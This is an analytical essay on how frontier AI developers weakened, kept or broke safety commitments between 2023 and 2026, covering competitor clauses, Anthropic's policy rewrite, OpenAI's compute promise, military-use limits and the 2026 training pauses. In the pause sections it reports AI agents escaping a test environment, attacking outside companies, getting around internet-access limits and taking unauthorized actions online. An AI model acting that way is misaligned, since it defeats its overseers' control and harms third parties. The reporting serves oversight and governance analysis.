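OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, but by December 2025 its main framework no longer did, while Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its own. OpenAI did not follow Google's example in its main framework. It brought the category back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote for regulators, because the European Union's code of practice for AI companies covers harmful manipulation. Even there, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory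 and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

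## What makes a company go back on a commitment?

Developers made most of their safety promises before they had a model dangerous enough for the promises to matter. As the models improved, several developers loosened the wording, and at least one seems not to have done what it said it would. Companies often say they were responding to rivals. The record partly supports this, but the rivals had usually done less than this explanation implies.

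### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. The company must first:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
2. acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment
3. judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
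4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The full framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is slightly broader than the announcement. It also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it, and in it OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and other parts of the revision at the time.

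OpenAI was not the first company to write such a clause. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that the company considers how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Three of these frameworks show how much the terms vary.

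| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do | What it must do in return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Develop or release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Meet the four conditions above |
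| Google DeepMind, April 2026 version | Offer a similarly capable public model with few safeguards | Treat the risk its own release adds as probably low | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's clause was originally much narrower. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, the policy allowed them if a rival was close to one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world.

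Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) explains such clauses by saying that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them. Securing a model's weights, for instance, achieves less if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another company. Google may also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI has to do better than the rival.

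A clause like this could in theory deter rivals, since retaliation sustains cooperation in the oligopoly models. A company has less to gain from cutting safeguards first if it expects OpenAI to respond by cutting safeguards too. But OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, so the rival would keep part of its advantage. The rival might even welcome OpenAI's response, because it would no longer stand out as careless.

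The clauses probably work better as permission to relax safeguards. Suppose attackers with access to one poorly guarded model have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and each additional such model adds one percentage point. Five more companies could each truthfully say that relaxing their own safeguards would add very little risk, but if all five did so, the chance would rise to 15%. OpenAI's third condition doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI would assess only its own adjustment.

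The public announcement is the most useful of the four conditions because it gives critics a chance to object. But OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards on an ordinary release are sufficient. The four conditions don't seem to apply to that decision, so a rival's carelessness could affect OpenAI's standards without any announcement.

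### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model needed stronger protections (known as ASL-3) than the company could provide at once, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

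Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Whether Anthropic must delay a model now depends on its competitors:

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- |
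| No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Yes, until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
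| None of these | No |

The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, which is a very high bar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a model reaches the corresponding threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's change in starting point may matter more than any single promise. Williams and Freund observe that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. If two evenly matched companies would each rather be careful as long as the other is, the old rule has both start out careful, with no reason to stop. Under the new rule, each waits for strong evidence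 that the other is being careful, and neither has to go first. This is the stag hunt again, and the new rule moves the companies' starting point away from the good outcome, where both are careful, and toward the bad one, where neither is.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It mostly gave up requirements for future protections. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, for example, went from a requirement to a recommendation. The company also added a public roadmap of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

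#### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for rivals to behave badly rather than responding to something they had done.

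In its announcement, Anthropic also described what had gone wrong with the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial it supported didn't settle the matter, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous for that. Meanwhile, American politics had turned against regulation.

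Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it more enthusiastically than the company does. He argues that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down, potentially for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below those thresholds, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

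He also thinks a promise changes behavior only if the company can keep it. Anthropic's promise to make its models resist attempts to extract weapons advice was difficult but achievable, and many teams worked to meet it. Nobody saw a realistic way to protect model weights from the best government hackers within a couple of years, so that promise mostly led to pessimism and projects that were unlikely to succeed.

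Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would do any good by pausing on its own. He thinks that, with the evidence so unclear, Anthropic would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. That situation is closer to the deadlock described in the first section.

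#### The critics' case

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Under the old policy, that would have meant openly breaking a famous promise. Now Anthropic can publish a report that admits the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead, which they expect to draw a much smaller reaction.

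They also point out that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The escape clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the policy as a binding commitment to pause. People who relied on it have less reason to trust the new promises.

Williams and Freund add that if the problem is really that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. With little sacrifice, it could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

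Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment is serious, but it supports other conclusions besides his. If a company can't be trusted to apply a test when the result could cost it a fortune, one remedy is to remove the cost, and another is to let someone else apply the test. Outside reviewers can only criticize, and Version 3.0 requires their review only when a model is highly capable and Anthropic has cut important material from the public report. In April 2026, according to its log of changes, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, the power to request a review in other cases.

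In METR's December count, seven other companies still had conditions for halting development, so on paper the rewrite looks like a defection. But some of those companies had escape clauses too.

Two months after Anthropic's revision, Google DeepMind instead strengthened its framework in at least two ways. It raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protections against insiders and well-funded criminals, and it introduced earlier thresholds for some dangers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this a meaningful improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment and doesn't specify who can block a release.

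### The missing 20%

OpenAI's best-known broken promise was about computing power, not a threshold. In July 2023, the company promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

When both men left in May 2024, Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never got close to 20%.

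The promise was less clear than it sounded. Spread evenly, it came to 5% of the July 2023 total each year, but OpenAI never said it would spread it evenly, so with three years left it could have argued that it wasn't late. Outsiders also couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, because they couldn't see how it divided its computing power. They learned of the shortfall only when people left the company.

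The promise should also have become easier to keep, because the 20% referred to a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the total. But in the year after ChatGPT's release, chips were scarce, and any the team used were unavailable for products. The promise had also lost an important protector in Sutskever, who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost his seat on the board when Altman returned. No rival had made a similar promise, so OpenAI wasn't reacting to a rival breaking one. The most likely explanation is that the company had more profitable uses for the chips and nobody with enough power insisted on keeping the promise.

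### Military work

Limits on military use look more like a downward ratchet, because several companies relaxed them within about a year.

| Date | Company | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its general ban on military use but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| November 2024 | Meta | Let US national security agencies and their contractors use its Llama models |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Began offering Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir |
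| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |

Google made its pledge after thousands of employees protested a contract to analyze drone footage for the US Defense Department. When it dropped the pledge, it cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead.

The companies loosened their rules one after another and the looser rules lasted, which fits a ratchet, but the evidence doesn't show that one company moved because another had. All four faced the same growing rivalry between the United States and China and had the same large customer. Meta also had a separate reason to help the American side, because it acted days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted one of its models. Each change probably made the next less embarrassing, but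 the rivalry and the shared customer explain most of the pattern.

#### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had also loosened its limits, so its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was only about the two it had kept, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The supply chain designation it received for refusing to drop them is meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense systems.

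The conduct of Anthropic's rivals was mixed. xAI agreed to supply models for classified networks before OpenAI made the deal that Axios reported. But after customers and some of its staff objected, OpenAI added more explicit language against domestic surveillance to its contract, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal may have slightly strengthened the terms of OpenAI's deal, though it didn't prevent it.

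The Pentagon also had less to lose by punishing Anthropic because other companies were willing to supply it. If every leading American developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use a weaker model. Just one company willing to sell without them gives the Pentagon an alternative, so this norm is about as fragile as the one against publishing weights.

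In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

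If it survives, a developer that wants to control how the military uses its models will risk losing more than the contract. A government would then be punishing companies for keeping a norm, the opposite of the legal liability that could help them escape a prisoner's dilemma.

### The July 2026 index

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

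Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, working mostly from public documents. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth despite being one of the four that had weakened their commitments, so the overall grade is a poor guide to whether a company keeps its commitments.

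The institute has long wanted aggressive action against AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their weights and leave safety controls to their customers. Fortune's report on OpenAI's clause and Axios' report on Anthropic's rewrite both quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as a critic, so the three stories are less independent than they look.

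Still, anyone can check the finding about pauses against the published policies, and it is clearly right for Anthropic. The companies mainly backed away from promises to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and Google strengthened its security standard.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The best-supported cause is that commitments become harder to keep as the threshold that triggers them gets closer. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated that standard for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be true, but the company reached this conclusion just as the requirement was about to apply.

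The larger rewrite followed a similar course. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic didn't abandon the subject, since it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but it no longer had to argue that the risks were acceptable.

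Companies revise promises early because doing so can cost less than waiting and breaking them. Suppose keeping a promise to delay a model would cost a company $1 billion, breaking it at the last moment would cost $500 million in lost trust, and rewriting it in advance would cost $200 million. If the company waits, it will break the promise if it ever applies, so its expected cost is $500 million multiplied by the chance of that happening. Once that chance passes 40%, rewriting is cheaper, so the company drops the promise even though it would probably never have had to keep it.

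Investors also make commitments harder to keep. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded for safety has to behave like a profit maximizer to raise the money it needs to stay at the frontier. But financial pressure can't explain everything. In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave up government business rather than drop its two military limits. Those limits were easy to understand and popular with customers, while a pause would have pleased few customers, and hardly anyone could have said exactly when it was due.

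*Unclear tests* don't give a company a motive to retreat, but they make it much easier to do so without an obvious breach. The best evidence is Anthropic's own account of its biological thresholds, and OpenAI's 20% promise had a similar weakness. Companies sometimes loosen clear tests too. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that shorter deadlines led to rushed, lower-quality work, which is plausible, but the extension also made the commitment easier to meet.

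Companies constantly cite *rivals' moves*, but most of the evidence concerns what they expected rivals to do. Anthropic changed its policy before the situation it feared had arisen, and no rival's behavior explains the missing 20%. Expectations alone can still break a norm, because in the stag hunt a company will abandon the norm first if it doubts that its rival will keep to it. When one company publicly rewrites its policy, the others have a new reason for doubt.

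The evidence on *government pressure* is strong for limits on military use and thin elsewhere. Military demand was probably the main reason companies loosened those limits, though the one company that the government is known to have punished for its limits kept them. On the pause commitment, Anthropic complained that the government had done too little. The company had counted on regulation to bind its rivals, and the regulation never came.

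*Changed beliefs about risk* explain some smaller revisions but have the least support as a general explanation. In 2024 Anthropic decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own didn't call for ASL-3 protections. In 2025 OpenAI limited its framework to dangers that met five criteria, including that the harm be severe and either sudden or irreversible, and then moved persuasion out of it. But Anthropic's new policy still describes dangers that could threaten humanity's existence, and it recommends stricter measures for the industry than Anthropic now promises to take alone. A belief that AI is less dangerous would be an honest reason to promise less, but it doesn't seem to be the reason here.

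## Have rivals followed when one developer slowed its training?

The best-known request for a training pause came from outside the leading companies. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies couldn't arrange that quickly, it called for governments to impose it.

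Elon Musk signed the letter, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and none of their companies announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched xAI in July.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify, because outsiders can't tell a company that is between two large training runs from one that has stopped for safety. Altman said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. If that was true, OpenAI spent at least part of the six months doing roughly what the letter asked, although Altman had criticized the letter.

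Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### The pauses of 2026

Several developers weakened their promises to pause in 2025 and 2026, but two of them stopped or delayed some training in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition mentioned in the first section, which later passed 1,200 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI stopped some of its training at about the same time, but the public didn't learn of this for another three weeks.

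Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good results. OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning, and Anthropic delayed pretraining.

| Developer and dates | What stopped | What went on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, sales to customers |
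| OpenAI, until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same, plus the training that had restarted |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Sales of existing products |
| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing products |

#### OpenAI's first pause

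OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first pause. In July, the company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies. Early tests also suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the July incident.

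OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately and let each restart once it met stricter rules. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The slowdown is also an exception to the pattern in the previous section, where companies loosened their promises as their models approached the relevant threshold.

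But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released GPT-6 Astra within days, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so the framework slowed the company by only weeks.

Outsiders could not verify OpenAI's account. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes commenters who called the safety work a black box. Some wondered whether other developers would blame safety when a training run was simply going badly. Altman said the delay would affect later releases but not the next model, so customers couldn't have noticed it at the time either.

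Rivals couldn't have joined OpenAI's two-week pause, because OpenAI disclosed it only on August 18, after it had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest runs were still on hold, but the hold lasted only ten more days. A rival that followed OpenAI would have had to start its own pause as OpenAI was finishing.

#### Nine hours of agreement

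By September 11, Altman had raised the idea at a staff meeting of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power because so many people were using Astra, and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position gives up less by training more slowly, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

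Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time the next day. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and at 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work.

All three leaders responded the same day and named Amodei or the essay, which is clear evidence that it influenced what they said, but much weaker evidence that it influenced their companies' training. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He meant taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and letting outside evaluators confirm this. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, all of which a company could accept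 without postponing any training runs.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he did not promise to slow down regardless of them. He also warned that democracies couldn't slow down by more than their lead over China. If that lead is about four months, as Mozilla's figure for Chinese open models suggests, companies could slow down by no more than that.

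In a stag hunt, where each leader will hold back only if they expect the others to, these endorsements could have helped. But a company that intends to race also gains if its rivals slow down, so it has just as much reason to endorse a slowdown. Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched a competitor less than four months later. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their statements would look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favor.

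#### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during a test. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company stopped training its most advanced models and stopped running the most capable ones internally. OpenAI said it would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again.

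Both activities resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier training. (The article dates the incident to September 2, apparently a misprint.)

The incident is enough to explain this pause, even though the pause came soon after the endorsements. OpenAI had just learned that the safeguards it added in August weren't sufficient, so it would have had good reason to stop even if no rival had mentioned pacing.

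The two pauses were a substantial interruption, totaling about 25 days, or roughly a third of the time between July 20, when OpenAI discovered the first incident, and October 1. The company also said the new security rules had caused great cost and delay to its research.

Outsiders learned more about the second pause than the first. OpenAI disclosed it five days into the pause and stated the conditions for ending it. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examined the company's internal system and announced on October 22, three weeks after OpenAI had restarted training, that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Their finding is useful evidence about security, but it doesn't show what OpenAI had stopped or whether it restarted too soon.

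A pause in training is harder for outsiders to detect than the accident that causes it, because a training run that doesn't happen leaves no traces on the internet. An agent that reaches the internet can leave them, which is how Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have been involved in another incident on the same weekend.

#### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026)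 in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for other work. Amodei called this a first step toward preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance. (Anthropic's pause on general release, announced at the same time, concerns sales rather than training.)

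This was the only one of the year's training pauses and delays whose stated cause was neither an incident nor a capability threshold, so it is the one most likely to reflect a norm. Amodei presented the company's actions as showing that it believes in the principles it wants Congress to adopt, so part of the purpose was to set an example.

As with OpenAI, outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. The new chips might have been late, or the training data unfinished. Anthropic's embedded evaluators should be able to find out, since they can talk to the staff who planned the run. They could also check whether engineers wait 14 days, which outsiders can't observe.

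### Did anyone follow?

A ratchet would start only if a rival paused because the first company had. The 2026 pauses provide two cases to check, one in which Anthropic could have followed OpenAI and one in which OpenAI could have followed Anthropic.

Anthropic announced no training delay until more than three months after OpenAI disclosed its first pause, though it had much the same reasons to stop. It had disclosed three security incidents of its own in July, and in early August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that both companies' newest models had taken unauthorized actions online during a routine test.

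OpenAI's accident seems to have influenced Anthropic more than OpenAI's response did. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing, the July incident and how much AI was speeding up its own development. He argued that every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it. An accident at one company can therefore make another more cautious without the second imitating the first. This resembles the effect of shared fear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies hold back because they raise their estimate of the danger.

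On November 30, hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and announced no matching delay. The timing suggests some connection to Amodei's announcement, though OpenAI may have written most of the post beforehand.

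By December 5, no other major developer had announced a slowdown. Five days is too short for a fair test, because companies plan large pretraining runs months ahead and a rival might be in the middle of one. If OpenAI or Google postponed its next large run without an accident prompting the delay, and credited Anthropic, that would be good evidence that it had followed Anthropic's lead.

None of the pauses depended on what rivals did. OpenAI stopped until it had repaired its systems, and Anthropic delayed for at least six weeks. Neither company said it would wait longer if a rival joined, so rivals had nothing to gain from joining except the safety benefit of their own restraint. Under Altman's idea of a coordinated pause, each company could have made its restraint depend on the others'. The companies would also have had to agree on what to stop, which the September endorsements left open.

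### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers announced no training pauses in 2026. Because they had made different promises, their inaction doesn't mean the same thing in each case.

Hassabis, Google's best-known AI leader, endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay and called for slower development. In January he had said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too, but that condition was never met. Google seemed to speed up soon after his endorsement. On November 18 it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) titled its report *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

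But release dates are a poor measure of training speed. The first of the four models came out less than three weeks after Hassabis's endorsement, so Google must have done most of its training before he gave it. A developer can also make several models from one pretraining run, by training the result further in different ways or by producing smaller copies, so the four releases might reflect one large run that finished in the summer.

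Release dates can mislead outsiders about whether a developer has slowed its training. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its two pauses, so anyone judging by its products would have thought it had not slowed down. A company can also stop releasing models while training and using stronger ones internally. To tell whether Google slowed down, outsiders would need to know when its large training runs started and how much computing power they used.

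Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, since he had previously accused rivals of bad faith and was trying to catch up with them. Agreeing that "Dario is right" committed xAI to nothing specific, and xAI announced no change in its training schedule. Meta's conduct is the easiest of the three to reconcile with its words. Its leaders didn't join the September endorsements, and the White House commitment Meta signed later that month sets no limit on speed. Meta published an open version of Muse Spark in October.

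Google, Meta and xAI have also had delays, but the reasons given have been performance or infrastructure problems. In May 2025, for example, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Such a delay slows a company as much as a pause for safety, but it doesn't show that the company would hold back a model that worked well.

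The evidence also doesn't show that these companies sped up to exploit OpenAI's pauses, as they might if restraint were a strategic substitute, meaning that restraint by one developer leads others to show less. A Google model took first place in one independent ranking in late October, but Google must have begun training it before learning of either pause. Any acceleration in response to the pauses would show up in models released in 2027.

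### What six weeks is worth

Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project estimated its effect using a model that forecasts when AI will automate AI research and other work. Lifland reported a median postponement of two to three days, or eight to twelve hours per week of delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The main reason is probably that Anthropic's research continues. Its engineers can use the time to find better training methods and test them in smaller runs. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned, which recovers most of the lost time. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

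The 14-day wait sounds shorter but looks more significant. According to the same forecasting model, applying the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait has more effect because it recurs with every new frontier model and delays the use of each model to build the next.

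These are medians from wide ranges of possible futures, and they depend on guesses about how much AI will speed up research. They also don't measure how much the delay slows the industry. If another developer were about to reach the same capabilities first, Anthropic could delay its own model without postponing the arrival of those capabilities.

The estimate also changes how much Anthropic seems to have sacrificed. In Gan's model, a company that actually fell six weeks behind two equal rivals would need the danger to fall by about 11.5% for the delay to be worthwhile. If it fell only two or three days behind, it would need less than 1%. Gan's version uses the same group's estimate of the danger, so these numbers aren't independent. Anthropic may still lose sales by launching a product later, and both it and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down hurts a company competitively. But losing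 two or three days doesn't show that a company would give up its lead.

Supporters of the delay can reply that it is valuable as a precedent. A leading company has now postponed a large training run without an accident, and its staff will learn how to do it again. Lifland partly agrees, calling the 14-day wait good practice for a technique the group would like to see used for longer. The group wants far more, including a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, but Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

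Anthropic's precedent could matter more than the delay itself even if it had only a modest influence. The AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic's example made such a rule five percentage points more likely, it would add three days to the expected delay, as much as postponing the training run does directly.

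A precedent can also discourage others. If Anthropic loses customers during the delay and nobody joins it, rivals will learn that a company that slows down does so alone. Yet Anthropic is estimated to have given up little, so a rival could do the same without losing much. Developers that won't postpone one training run by six weeks, when doing so would set them back a few days in the race, are unlikely to agree to the many years of slowdown that the AI Futures Project thinks it would take to make the risk very small.

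## Who notices when a developer breaks a norm, and what does it cost?

When OpenAI first paused some of its training in 2026, the public heard about it only after the pause had ended. A company that promised to pause but quietly kept training would be at least as hard to catch, and catching it would achieve little without consequences. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Of the six arrangements for governing AI that Rost compares, the leading developers' voluntary commitments have the weakest design.

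### What outsiders can check

| Norm | What reveals a breach | Likely delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding weights | Anyone can download them | Hours |
| Publishing a system card at release | There is no card | Days |
| Keeping a safety framework's promises | The new text differs from the old | Days, if somebody compares them |
| Giving safety research a share of computing power | Staff talk | About ten months for OpenAI's 20% promise |
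| Limiting military use | A contract may become public, but use on classified networks stays secret | Unknown |
| Pausing training, or limiting the use of an unreleased model | The company or an outside evaluator discloses it | Weeks, months or never |

The norms that outsiders can easily check are all about documents, except the one on withholding weights. The norms they can't check are mostly about what a developer does with its most capable models.

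Companies also do better on the safety work that outsiders can see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which is roughly how ready a company is to control far more capable AI. OpenAI got a B- and a D+, and Google DeepMind a B- and a D. We would expect this gap if companies neglected the work nobody can see, but it doesn't prove that they do, because controlling such AI is also a much harder problem than publishing reports.

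### Models that only the developer can use

Rivals can't test a model before its release, and developers sometimes use their best models internally for months.

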